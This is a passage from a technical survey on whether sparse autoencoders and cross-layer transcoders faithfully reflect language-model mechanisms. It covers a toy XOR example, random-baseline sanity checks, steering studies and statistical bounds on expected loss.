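The closest thing to a training test of Olah's proposal is a loss that pulls each latent's reading and writing directions towards a combination of four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski used it on a transcoder whose reading directions started out as neuron directions. Compared with ordinary training, the similarity rose from 0.225 to 0.232, but the KL divergence also rose, from 1.29 to 1.38. Starting from neuron directions without the extra loss gave a similarity of 0.238 and a lower KL divergence of 1.16.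 The loss acts on weights, not Jacobians, so this weak result is little evidence for or against Olah's proposal.

Despite its similar name, *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) aims to reduce the number of connections a person has to read, not to train a replacement layer that responds as the original does. It trains one SAE on an MLP's input and one on its output, with a penalty that makes the Jacobian from the first set of latents to the second mostly zeros.

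### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

Olah's example concerns a single layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests CLTs, which can also write to later layers, on a two-layer model with hand-set weights. The model has four inputs, each either 1 (true) or −1 (false), and computes

$$(a\ \mathrm{XOR}\ b)\ \mathrm{AND}\ (c\ \mathrm{XOR}\ d),$$

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Four neurons in the first layer detect the ways in which a pair can differ:

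$$\begin{aligned} e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1). \end{aligned}$$

One neuron in the second layer combines them:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

All nine quantities have their own directions in the residual stream, so it is always clear which part of the stream holds what. Three inputs show how the model works:

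| $(a, b, c, d)$ | $e$ | $f$ | $g$ | $h$ | $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, -1, -1, 1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1, -1, 1, 1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row both pairs differ, so $e$ and $h$ are 1, and the second layer computes $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly by using eight latents in the first layer as a lookup table, and it activated no latents in the second layer. Four of the eight correspond to the four input combinations for which the whole expression is true. The other four respond when one of the XORs is false and cancel incorrect contributions.

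For the input $(1, -1, -1, 1)$, the CLT activates the latent for that combination. The latent can recognize the combination in one step if its reading direction is also $(1, -1, -1, 1)$. Its dot product is then 4 with this input and at most 2 with any other, so with a threshold between 2 and 4 it activates only on this input. The latent then writes $e = h = 1$ to the first layer's output and $i = 1$ directly to the second layer's output. A circuit drawn from the CLT would show the inputs causing $i$, with $e$ and $h$ as side effects.

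The original model and the CLT respond differently when $e$ and $h$ are removed from the stream between the two layers. The original's second layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0-1) = 0$, so its answer changes to false. The CLT's answer stays true because its value for $i$ never depended on $e$ or $h$. Separate transcoders trained for each layer also gave perfect reconstruction, but their second-layer latents read only from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ and fired only when the answer was true, as in the original.

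This also shows the limits of Olah's comparison with sorting algorithms. The CLT matches the original model's memory after every step, but it computes the later contents from the inputs instead of from the previous step. A loss on errors at later layers, like the one Braun and colleagues used, would not penalize this, because the activations are exactly right after both layers.

Comparing Jacobians at the second layer would detect it. On the input above, a small increase in any of $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$ raises the original's $i$ by the same amount, whereas a CLT with no active second-layer latents doesn't respond. But penalizing this difference would also work against the purpose of CLTs. When several layers in a row strengthen the same feature, a CLT is meant to represent this with a single latent. The original's later layers still respond to their inputs in that case, so the penalty would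 apply there too.

*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes CLTs for Pythia-70M in which each latent depends on only a few earlier ones. Such a replacement model might reconstruct the activations by a different mechanism, so training includes a term meant to keep it close to an ordinary CLT. The post assumes that an ordinary CLT can't deviate much from the original model's mechanism, since it takes the original activations as input and has only one nonlinear step. The XOR model calls this assumption into question, because its CLT has both properties and still skips a layer.

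### Why skipping costs so little

A CLT trained with a TopK rule pays nothing for writing to more layers, because an active latent counts once however many layers it writes to. CLTs with a sparsity penalty usually do pay something, since the penalty multiplies a latent's value by the length of its writing directions. But it treats the writing directions for all layers as one long vector. If a latent writes to $N$ layers with a vector of length 1 each time, the combined length is

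$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \cdots + 1^2} = \sqrt N.$$

With $N$ separate latents, each writing to its own layer, the total penalty would be $N$. For 16 layers, the penalty is 4 for one shared latent and 16 for separate latents. A shortcut from an early layer therefore has a lower penalty than a faithful chain of latents whenever both reproduce the activations equally well.

However, a shortcut can need many more latents, which should limit how often it is useful. To check that $k$ pairs all differ, the original design needs $2k + 1$ neurons, while a lookup table needs a latent for each of the $2^k$ combinations that make the answer true. Two pairs need 5 neurons or 4 latents (plus those that cancel errors), while ten pairs need 21 neurons or 1,024 latents. The researchers accept that lookup tables may be impractical for more complex computations. But a CLT with millions of latents has room for many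 small lookup tables, and it can also shorten just part of a long computation.

The most direct remedy would be to measure the length for each layer separately and add the lengths up, so that the penalty for writing to $N$ layers is $N$. The researchers had not tested this. One reader who tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little change in how active latents were spread over the layers. Another option is to let latents write only to the next few layers, which would also save memory, but a latent could still skip steps within its range.

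### Signs of skipping in language models

If CLTs take shortcuts in real models, their early layers should have a disproportionate number of active latents. The researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 latents per layer, using 100 million tokens of web text. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as its later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. Both were trained jointly over all layers in the same way, so the imbalance is probably due to the CLT's ability to write across layers. The imbalance doesn't show that the CLT skips real steps, because the CLT would also use a single early latent to represent a feature that many layers strengthen.

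The researchers then drew attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B on several dozen prompts and added up how much each layer contributed to the top prediction. With per-layer transcoders, the total grew steadily with depth. With a CLT, nearly all of it came from the first two layers. This comparison is less controlled because different teams trained the per-layer transcoders and the CLT.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a latent writes to later layers, the less its reading direction resembles that of any neuron in its own layer, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, although resemblance to a single neuron is only an indirect sign of faithfulness.

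The most detailed example is a sentence from the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. In the per-layer transcoders' graph, two groups of late-layer latents contribute to this prediction. One promotes any form of "sell", such as "sold" or "selling", and the other promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. This graph suggests that the model combines general grammar with some memory of the licence. The CLT's graph also has latents for forms of "sell", but they connect mostly to latents in the first two layers that respond to particular tokens or fire almost everywhere. The CLT's graph has no counterpart to the verb group, so in it the model appears simply to have memorized the text.

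The verb latents seem to correspond to something in the model. They fired as expected on 11 of 20 newly written prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers pushed them in the opposite direction, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same change had a similar effect on a made-up licence, which the model can't have memorized.

This is good evidence that the CLT's graph leaves out a direction that can affect the verb's form. It is weaker evidence that the model normally gets "sell" this way, since intervening on a direction can change an answer the model reached another way. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT might be right in this case and that the intermediate steps might be artifacts of the per-layer transcoders. They have no known algorithm to check against, as they did for the XOR model.

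### Does the mechanism matter if the outputs agree?

One reader objected that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about inputs unlike the training data. The reader asked for such an example in the XOR model, perhaps with inputs other than 1 and −1. If $a = 3$, $b = -3$ and $c = d = 1$, then $e = 5$ and $i = 4$, so the original model reports that both pairs differ although $c$ and $d$ are equal. The CLT was trained on only the 16 ordinary inputs, so it might not make the same mistake.

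Georg Lange, who proposed the research question, agreed that the test would be interesting but disagreed that faithfulness just means passing it. Two models might both multiply any numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Lange therefore considers faithfulness a stronger claim than good generalization. Another reader suggested that a one-layer CLT could be a faithful account of the XOR model, since a single MLP can compute the same function. Lange replied that the original model has two steps and that a CLT is supposed to show how the model solved the task.

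The disagreement is partly about what circuits are for. Lange's two multipliers are interchangeable for someone who only wants to predict a model's answers, but not for someone who wants to know whether the model carries out an intermediate calculation. The difference between the multipliers is testable, because changing a partial result halfway through would affect their answers differently. Similarly, in the XOR model, removing $e$ and $h$ distinguishes the CLT from the original without any new inputs. Olah's transcoder is inadequate even for predicting answers, because its outputs become wrong as soon as an input differs slightly from $p$.

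## Tests of the learned features: random baselines, readouts and edits

Researchers don't have a list of the steps built into a real language model, so they check whether the latents behave as genuine features should. A short description should fit each latent, a few latents should be enough to detect a concept, and editing them should change one thing about the model's answers without changing others. But SAEs with partly random weights also do quite well on these tests, so a good score is weaker evidence of genuine features than it appears.

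### Three common tests

In automated interpretability scoring, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests each latent on 100 texts, half of which activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5.

Because the other 50 texts are random, a loose description can still score well. If a latent fires only on dates, the description "numbers" will still separate most of its texts from ordinary prose. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore consider a description well supported only if it also works on texts chosen to be confusing. The score can also be too low. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that it depends on both the quality of the description and the interpretability of the latent, so a clear latent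 with a poor description scores badly.

Sparse probing starts from a labelled concept, such as positive sentiment. Researchers pick the one or five latents whose average values differ most between texts with and without the concept, and train a simple classifier on those alone. Guessing again gives an accuracy of 0.5. High accuracy means that a few latents hold most of the information about the concept.

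The usual test of causal editing is RAVEL, which uses facts about cities. For example, to make a model place Paris in Japan, researchers replace some of the latent values on the token "Paris" with those from "Tokyo", using training to select which latents to replace. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that replaces nothing would get about 0 for the first and 1 for the second, so a score near 0.5 means that the edit did not separate the intended fact from the others.

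### SAEs with random parts

An SAE that can't learn its directions should fail these tests if only genuine features can pass them. In February 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this with three SAEs whose training was restricted. The frozen-decoder SAE keeps its random writing directions throughout training, while its encoder learns as usual. The soft-frozen-decoder SAE can adjust its writing directions, but after every step the training code pulls back any whose cosine similarity to its starting direction has fallen below 0.8. The frozen-encoder SAE keeps its random reading directions and learns only its activation thresholds and decoder.

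The paper's headline scores for these baselines are 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. But the probing and editing scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The table gives averages over three seeds at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs have 73,728 latents, an L0 of 160 and a BatchTopK encoder, which works like TopK but distributes the active latents across a whole batch.

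| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder in the table starts with a small advantage because its directions come from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations.

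They also repeated the comparison at another layer, in Llama-3-8B and with JumpReLU encoders. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons are too imprecise to show that the scores are equal. The editing results outside layer 12 of Gemma are also uninformative, because trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there and a baseline could get close to that with an edit that does nothing.

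### What the random scores imply

Each baseline freezes one half of the SAE and trains the other. Interpretability scoring and sparse probing use only the latents' values, which come from the encoder, so an SAE with a frozen decoder can do well on both because its encoder is still trained. The frozen encoder is the fair control for these two tests, and it did clearly worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, and with one latent it achieved 62% of the trained SAE's probing accuracy above chance.

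That is still a lot for random reading directions, and the large number of latents helps to explain it. If the accuracies of individual random latents varied independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best of 73,728 would be expected to reach about 71%. The researchers therefore warn that a large SAE will contain latents that match a concept by chance.

The soft-frozen decoder's editing score is more troubling, because RAVEL also depends on the writing directions. These are less random than the name suggests, however. A direction at the limit of a cosine of 0.8 has the form

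$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it. The paper calculates that the chance of even one latent starting within the limit of a given feature direction is below $10^{-315}$. That makes a close match practically impossible, but training can still choose $u$ freely and give a latent a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

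A tighter limit, a cosine of 0.95, reduces this freedom by capping the length of the learned part at 0.31. Variance explained fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. An SAE can thus edit facts well even if its writing directions are mostly random, so none of the three scores is good evidence that those directions are the model's own. This matters because steering and circuit analysis both depend on them.

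Ordinary SAEs may begin in a similar state. After 5% of its training, one JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its writing directions were still close to their random start. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports a similar delay in SAEs for a small transformer trained on an algorithmic task. The reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but the SAEs' directions continued to become more alike across seeds for over 1,000 epochs. Stopping training when the loss levels off may therefore produce an SAE whose directions have barely begun to settle.

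Another control randomizes the language model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with randomized weights. In many settings, these SAEs scored similarly on interpretability and reconstruction to SAEs trained on the original models. A random network still carries information about its input words, so a latent can respond to a recognizable kind of text without reflecting anything the model has learned.

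### Tests against known features

TopK recovered nearly every known direction on artificial data in which all features were equally common. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also used a more realistic version, in which the most common features could be active on about one sample in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%. The recovered features were nearly all among the most frequent. Learning a feature that is almost never active reduces the average squared error very little, so training tends to miss it.

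TopK's advantage on artificial data doesn't seem to carry over to real activations, where TopK SAEs with frozen parts were again competitive with trained ones. The researchers present these results as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train the three baselines on the same data and report the gap between the SAE and the baselines on each test.

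Chanin's audit, published three months later, is the closest thing to a reply and is more favourable to sparse probing. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, each with 4,096 latents, on artificial activations with 16,384 known features. SAEs whose writing directions were closer to the true ones tended to score higher on sparse probing. For single features common enough for the SAEs to learn, the rank correlation was 0.70 with one latent and 0.76 with four. For features that were too rare, it was only 0.01 and 0.23, as it should be. With 16 latents, however, the test barely distinguished the SAEs. Almost all of them scored above 0.99, although the average cosine between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

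The two papers are compatible, since a test can rank SAEs roughly correctly and still give a high score to one with a random decoder. Better data would help to measure the gap between that SAE and a trained one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used the standard version of sparse probing, which has five datasets. On its one-latent test, the trained SAE scored 0.029 higher than the SAE with a frozen decoder, which is below Chanin's noise threshold of 0.035 for single runs. A newer version with 113 datasets lowers that threshold to 0.004. The standard version is also too noisy to compare similar SAEs reliably. When Chanin compared four variants that differed in one setting, a different one scored highest on the one-latent test for each of the three training seeds.

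### Does interpretability predict steering?

Steering means adding a latent's writing direction to the residual stream while the model writes, in order to bring a concept into the text:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,m\,v.$$

Here $v$ is the writing direction, $m$ is a typical scale for the latent, such as its maximum activation, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If interpretable latents are the model's own features, SAEs with more interpretable latents should be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this on 90 SAEs across three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), five types of encoder and six values of L0 from about 50 to 820.

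For each SAE, they computed an automated interpretability score and steered with 100 randomly chosen latents. A language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 on whether they contained the concept, followed the instruction and were fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores zero overall.

The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between interpretability and steering was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Leaving ties aside, the more interpretable SAE in a random pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time. Some of the association may come from L0, which can affect both scores. Among SAEs with matched L0, the average correlation was 0.17, and its interval included zero. The correlation was 0.54 at an L0 of 50 and −0.22 at 520.

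Wang and colleagues then looked for latents that steer well. They measured the model's confidence as

$$C_k = -\frac1k \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top } k} \log p_j,$$

the average negative log-probability of the $k$ most likely next tokens, and chose the latents that changed it most when amplified. This improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected latents, the correlation with interpretability was about zero.

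The drop to zero is partly expected, because restricting a sample to strong performers usually weakens correlations within it. The study also used only one layer per model and ten instructions per concept, five to choose the steering strength and five to score the result. Still, a weak relationship makes sense, because the interpretability score depends on when a latent fires, whereas steering uses only its writing direction. The random baselines show that an SAE can have a good encoder and a poor decoder.

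Even successful steering doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample that Makelov and others published in 2024. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 depending on some concept, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, although later layers would respond if it changed. A researcher takes the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which correlates perfectly with the concept, and replaces the component of $(1, 0)$ along it with the component from $(-1, 0)$. The result is

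$$(1,0) - (1,1) = (0,-1).$$

The second coordinate is now −1, so the model's answer changes through a path that was inactive before the edit. Edits like this could score well on RAVEL too, because training selects whichever latents produce the desired answers.

### Protecting what a linear readout can recover

Some uses of an activation require only that a simple classifier can extract information from it. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026) trains SAEs to preserve the information that newly fitted linear classifiers, or readouts, could extract from an activation. End-to-end training instead preserves what the model's own later layers get from it.

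Let the rows of $X$ be the activations at $n$ tokens, and let $y$ contain a number to predict for each token. Ridge regression fits a linear readout with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. Its predictions are $K_X y$, where

$$K_X = X(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top.$$

If $\hat X$ contains the SAE's reconstructions, $\lVert K_X y - K_{\hat X}\,y\rVert^2$ measures how much the predictions change when one fits the readout to $\hat X$ instead. The training loss combines this with squared error:

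$$\mathcal L = \alpha\,\frac{\lVert X - \hat X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2} + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert (K_X - K_{\hat X})Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert K_X Y\rVert_F^2}.$$

The columns of $Y$ are random targets, so training needs no labelled concepts. The encoder enforces sparsity separately. The squared error is still necessary because rotating all the activations together leaves $K_X$ unchanged. Unlike a new classifier, the frozen layers of the language model could not adapt to that rotation.

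The new term gives less weight to large directions. If $\sigma^2$ is the total squared activation along a direction, dropping the direction costs $\sigma^2$ under squared error but only

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+n\lambda}\right)^2$$

under the readout term. In the earlier example, the coordinate that no later layer uses has a squared size of 100 and the one that decides between "is" and "are" has a squared size of 1. With $n\lambda = 1$, the costs are 0.98 and 0.25, a ratio of about 4 instead of 100. Dropping the unused coordinate still costs more, so a training method that could keep only one would make the same choice as before. To reverse it, one would have to give targets that depend on the second coordinate about four times as much weight. On artificial data, weighting a chosen set of targets in this way reduced the distortion of their readouts by 25%, with no visible loss in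 reconstruction.

The main experiment used random targets with no such weighting. It compared three pairs of SAEs, trained after block 8 of GPT-2 small with about 32 active latents. The two SAEs in each pair differed only in their loss. The new loss reduced readout distortion by 10.6 to 11.4% and slightly lowered the squared error. The new SAEs were clearly better than the ordinary ones on 67 to 69% of the random targets tested and clearly worse on 9 to 10%.

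The method did less well on measures outside its own objective. The new SAEs were slightly better on average KL divergence but worse at making GPT-2 choose the right name after "gave a book to". In one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, classifiers that used only five latents were also worse at detecting concepts when the SAE was trained with the new loss. The difference was tiny, but it shows that the reconstruction as a whole can preserve information without concentrating it in a few latents.

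### Training on the model's own text

The training text also affects which latents an SAE learns. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suggest that text unlike the model's own training data produces latents that reflect the text more than the model. They therefore prompt the model with only the start-of-document marker and have it generate text, repeating this until they have about 100 million tokens. They then run the model on this text and train an ordinary TopK SAE on the activations.

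To measure stability, they trained each SAE with two seeds and calculated the share of latents that had a counterpart in the other run with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On Pythia-2.8B, the share was 29% with self-generated text and 13 to 22% with three collections of instructions and answers. On Pythia-1.4B, it was 71% with self-generated text and nearly the same with two of the three instruction collections.

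Ordinary web text is a stronger baseline, and latents learned from it are usually more stable than the method's. In Llama 3.2 3B, 18% of latents recurred with self-generated text, compared with 22% with either of two web collections. Cho and colleagues think web text is varied enough to cover what the model knows. Their generated text may be too narrow, since only 0.4% of Gemma 2B's vocabulary appeared as the first word of a generated document.

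The self-trained SAEs did better on other measures. They gave the most accurate classifiers in 12 of 18 comparisons with SAEs trained on web text, although these classifiers used whole representations rather than a few latents. In five of seven models, they also had fewer "fake features", which is Cho and colleagues' term for latents that fire on more than 10% of random token sequences. The term is too strong, because a latent that fires often can still have a role in the model. Cho and colleagues did not check whether people could interpret the individual latents. The results suggest that self-generated text is a reasonable substitute where suitable data is scarce, but they don't show that it reveals more of the model's mechanism.

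### When the most important latents are accidents of training

Researchers often study the latents whose removal most damages the model's predictions. In November 2026, Delisle and Tan found that in many models, these latents are the least likely to recur when researchers retrain the SAE. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no counterpart in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents.

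The cause is the same massive activations that inflate variance explained. One direction holds most of the variance, and an SAE can build it from one latent that points along it or from several that point partly along it. Suppose the dominant direction is the first coordinate and the SAE has to produce $(60, 0)$. Two latents with value 50 and writing directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$ do this exactly, because their second coordinates cancel. Removing the second latent leaves $(30, 40)$. The change from 0 to 40 in the second coordinate can badly disrupt later layers, so the latent looks very important, even though another training run could have used a different pair.

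Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the part of each top latent's contribution that lies outside the dominant direction. In four models, this did 88 to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent. Only about 1% of the latents in use are of this kind. Across all latents, importance and recurrence were weakly positively correlated, so the problem mostly affects the very top of the ranking.

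The sparsity rule also affects which latents an SAE learns. TopK limits only the number of active latents. Two latents with values of 50 produced $(60, 0)$, but a single latent along the dominant direction could have produced it with a value of 60, so a penalty on the sum of values favours the single latent. Adding this penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2 raised the share of top latents that recur from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction error.

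Passing the dominant direction around the SAE also works, raising the share to between 73 and 99.5% in the affected models. With an existing SAE, one can instead leave latents that partly align with this direction out of the ranking. Delisle and Tan tried this on a task where editing five of the top 50 latents should switch the model between "is" and "are". Success rose from 0 to 32% in Pythia-1.4B, but only to 9% in GPT-2 and 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Leaving out the accidental latents therefore helps, but doesn't ensure that the remaining ones control the behaviour.

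Passing the dominant direction around the SAE changed average sparse probing accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model, so a researcher who relied on that test would not have noticed that the top of the importance ranking was mostly arbitrary.

### Which tests cover end-to-end training

Researchers have run some of these tests on SAEs trained with a loss on the model's output. Braun and colleagues scored the descriptions of latents in their combined SAEs and compared latents across seeds. Karvonen ran sparse probing and RAVEL on SAEs trained or fine-tuned with KL divergence, with mixed results. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* did not train any of its random baselines with an output loss, and it did not test transcoders. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, *FaithfulSAE*, the steering study and the study of massive activations also used SAEs trained without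 an output loss.

The random baseline is the most important omission. Suppose an SAE with fixed random writing directions, trained end to end, damaged the model's predictions almost as little as a normal end-to-end SAE with the same L0. The low damage would then be very weak evidence of which directions the model uses. This is a real possibility for output-only training, since Braun and colleagues trained with different seeds and got quite different latents but similar losses.

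Training on the output may help with massive activations. Braun and colleagues found a large cluster of latents near the dominant direction in their reconstruction-only SAE at layer 10, but the cluster was almost absent from the combined SAE. This suggests that the combined SAE uses far fewer latents to reconstruct that direction. They did not test whether the combined SAE's most important latents recur across seeds.

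## Stress tests and mathematical guarantees

Nearly all the faithfulness scores so far are averages over a sample of ordinary text. A component with a good average can still fail badly on a few inputs, and its average can be different on text outside the sample. Two recent papers address these problems with mathematical guarantees, one bounding the expected loss on unseen text and the other bounding the worst error near a given input.

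### What an average leaves out

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) measured how far a circuit's worst case can be from its average. It tested a published circuit in GPT-2 small that chooses the right name after "gave a book to", replacing all activations outside the circuit with those from another sentence. Across a million pairs of sentences, the KL divergence from the full model averaged 5.15 but reached 14.64. Many of the worst sentences mentioned a kiss or a necklace, so parts of the model outside the circuit may become active when the object is romantic. The circuit for the date task did better, with a highest divergence of 5.31 and the same top prediction as the full model even in the ten worst cases.

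*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that SAEs have higher reconstruction error on less common tokens, which contribute little to the average error. Training can target the largest errors instead of the average, but *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) found that this raised the average error.

Random sampling can at least bound how often large errors occur. Suppose we measure the KL divergence on $n$ independent inputs and sort the results from smallest to largest. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove that the value at position $(p+\epsilon)n$ is at or above the true $p$-th quantile with probability at least $1 - e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. By their exact calculation, 1,282 inputs are enough to bound the 95th percentile with 95% confidence if $\epsilon = 0.01$. This does not limit the error on the worst 5% of inputs. If one input in 10,000 causes a failure, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of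 containing no such input.

### A bound on the expected loss

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use a copy of the model with an SAE inserted to derive an upper bound on the original model's expected loss. If the SAE loses most of the information that later layers need, the bound becomes too high to be useful, so they treat a low bound as evidence that the SAE preserves the model's predictive behaviour.

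The method needs a loss with a known maximum. Ordinary cross-entropy has none, because a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. They therefore mix the model's probabilities equally with a uniform guess over its vocabulary of $V$ tokens:

$$\tilde p = \tfrac12\,p + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1V.$$

The loss is the average of $-\log_2 \tilde p$ over a passage of 32 tokens, measured in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats). For GPT-2 it always lies between about 1.0 and 16.6 bits. Let $\Delta$ be the width of this range, here 15.6 bits.

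They first run the SAE on 2.24 million tokens of web text and collect every latent that activates into a pool $G$. Then they measure three quantities on $N$ new passages:

- $\hat R(S_G)$ is the average loss of the model with the SAE inserted, using only latents in the pool.
- $\hat\epsilon$ is the average absolute difference between the original model's loss on a passage and its loss with the full SAE.
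- $\hat\eta$ is the share of passages on which the SAE needs a latent that is missing from the pool.

Without the hats, the same symbols stand for the true averages over unseen text. Let $M$ be the original model and $S$ the model with the full SAE. The original's loss can exceed that of $S$ by at most the gap, so $R(M) \le R(S) + \epsilon$. Restricting the SAE to the pool changes nothing unless a latent is missing, and in that case it changes the loss by at most $\Delta$. Together these give

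$$R(M) \le R(S_G) + \epsilon + \Delta\eta.$$

The remaining step is to replace the true averages with measured ones. Hoeffding's inequality covers averages of $N$ independent values that lie in a range of width $w$. The true average exceeds the measured one by more than $w\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2N}$ with probability at most $\delta$. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal accept a total failure probability $\delta$ of 5% and allot a third of it to each quantity:

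$$R(M) \le \hat R(S_G) + \hat\epsilon + \Delta\hat\eta + 2c_3 + c_6, \qquad\text{where}\qquad c_k = \Delta\sqrt{\ln(k/\delta)/2N}.$$

The term with the factor 2 contains the corrections for the loss and for the missing latents, which are equal because $\Delta$ multiplies $\eta$. The last term corrects the gap, and has a 6 because this correction uses a two-sided version of the inequality. For GPT-2 with 2,000 passages, the measured loss with the SAE is 7.39 bits, and the gap and the missing latents together add 0.25 bits. The corrections for the loss, the missing latents and the gap add another 0.50, 0.50 and 0.54 bits, so the bound is 9.18 bits. Four times as many passages would halve the corrections.

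A stricter version must hold for every possible pool of the same size at once. It adds $\ln\binom{m}{P}$ to $\ln(3/\delta)$ in the correction for the loss, where $m$ is the number of latents in the SAE and $P$ is the number in the pool. The stricter version is not statistically necessary, because the pool is fixed before the test, but the researchers include it as a stress test.

The table gives both bounds in bits per token. They are shown at roughly the smallest number of passages at which the stricter bound was better than a uniform guess.

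| Model and SAE layer | Passages | Original loss | Loss with SAE | Bound | Stricter bound | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 6 | 2,000 | 7.19 | 7.39 | 9.18 | 13.96 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B, 12 | 3,008 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 8.34 | 16.91 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B, 30 | 5,008 | 5.30 | 6.21 | 8.24 | 16.46 | 16.97 |

The amount of text used to build the pool made a large difference for Llama, whose SAE has 131,072 latents. With 0.28 million tokens, 25% of the test passages needed a latent missing from the pool, and the bound at 10,000 passages was 12.05 bits. With 2.24 million tokens, the share fell to 0.3% and the bound to 7.92 bits.

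### The effect of depth

The Llama SAE in the table is at layer 30, with only one layer after it. Results at earlier layers were much worse. In the next table, "limit" is the value the bound would approach with unlimited test text, and the last column refers to the stricter bound.

| Llama layer | Gap (bits) | Same top token | Limit of the bound (bits) | Passages needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 0.8% | 26.29 | never enough |
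| 12 | 6.84 | 14.7% | 19.32 | never enough |
| 16 | 5.45 | 18.1% | 17.05 | never enough |
| 20 | 3.45 | 36.2% | 12.52 | 450,000 |
| 24 | 2.61 | 46.6% | 10.72 | 150,000 |
| 28 | 2.56 | 49.6% | 10.55 | 90,000 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 67.0% | 7.17 | 10,000 |

To find out why, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the activations of the two models layer by layer. At layers 4 and 8, the SAE's error was already noticeable at the start and grew sharply within a layer or two. At layers 24 to 30, it started small and barely grew. Later SAEs therefore reconstruct activations better, and the layers after them amplify the error less. In GPT-2 small, the bound hardly changed with depth, so this pattern isn't universal.

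The test itself causes part of the damage because it limits every SAE to 64 active latents, while the Llama SAEs normally use 192. At layer 30, the stricter bound took about 1,000 passages with 128 active latents and about 774,000 with 16.

### What it takes to pass

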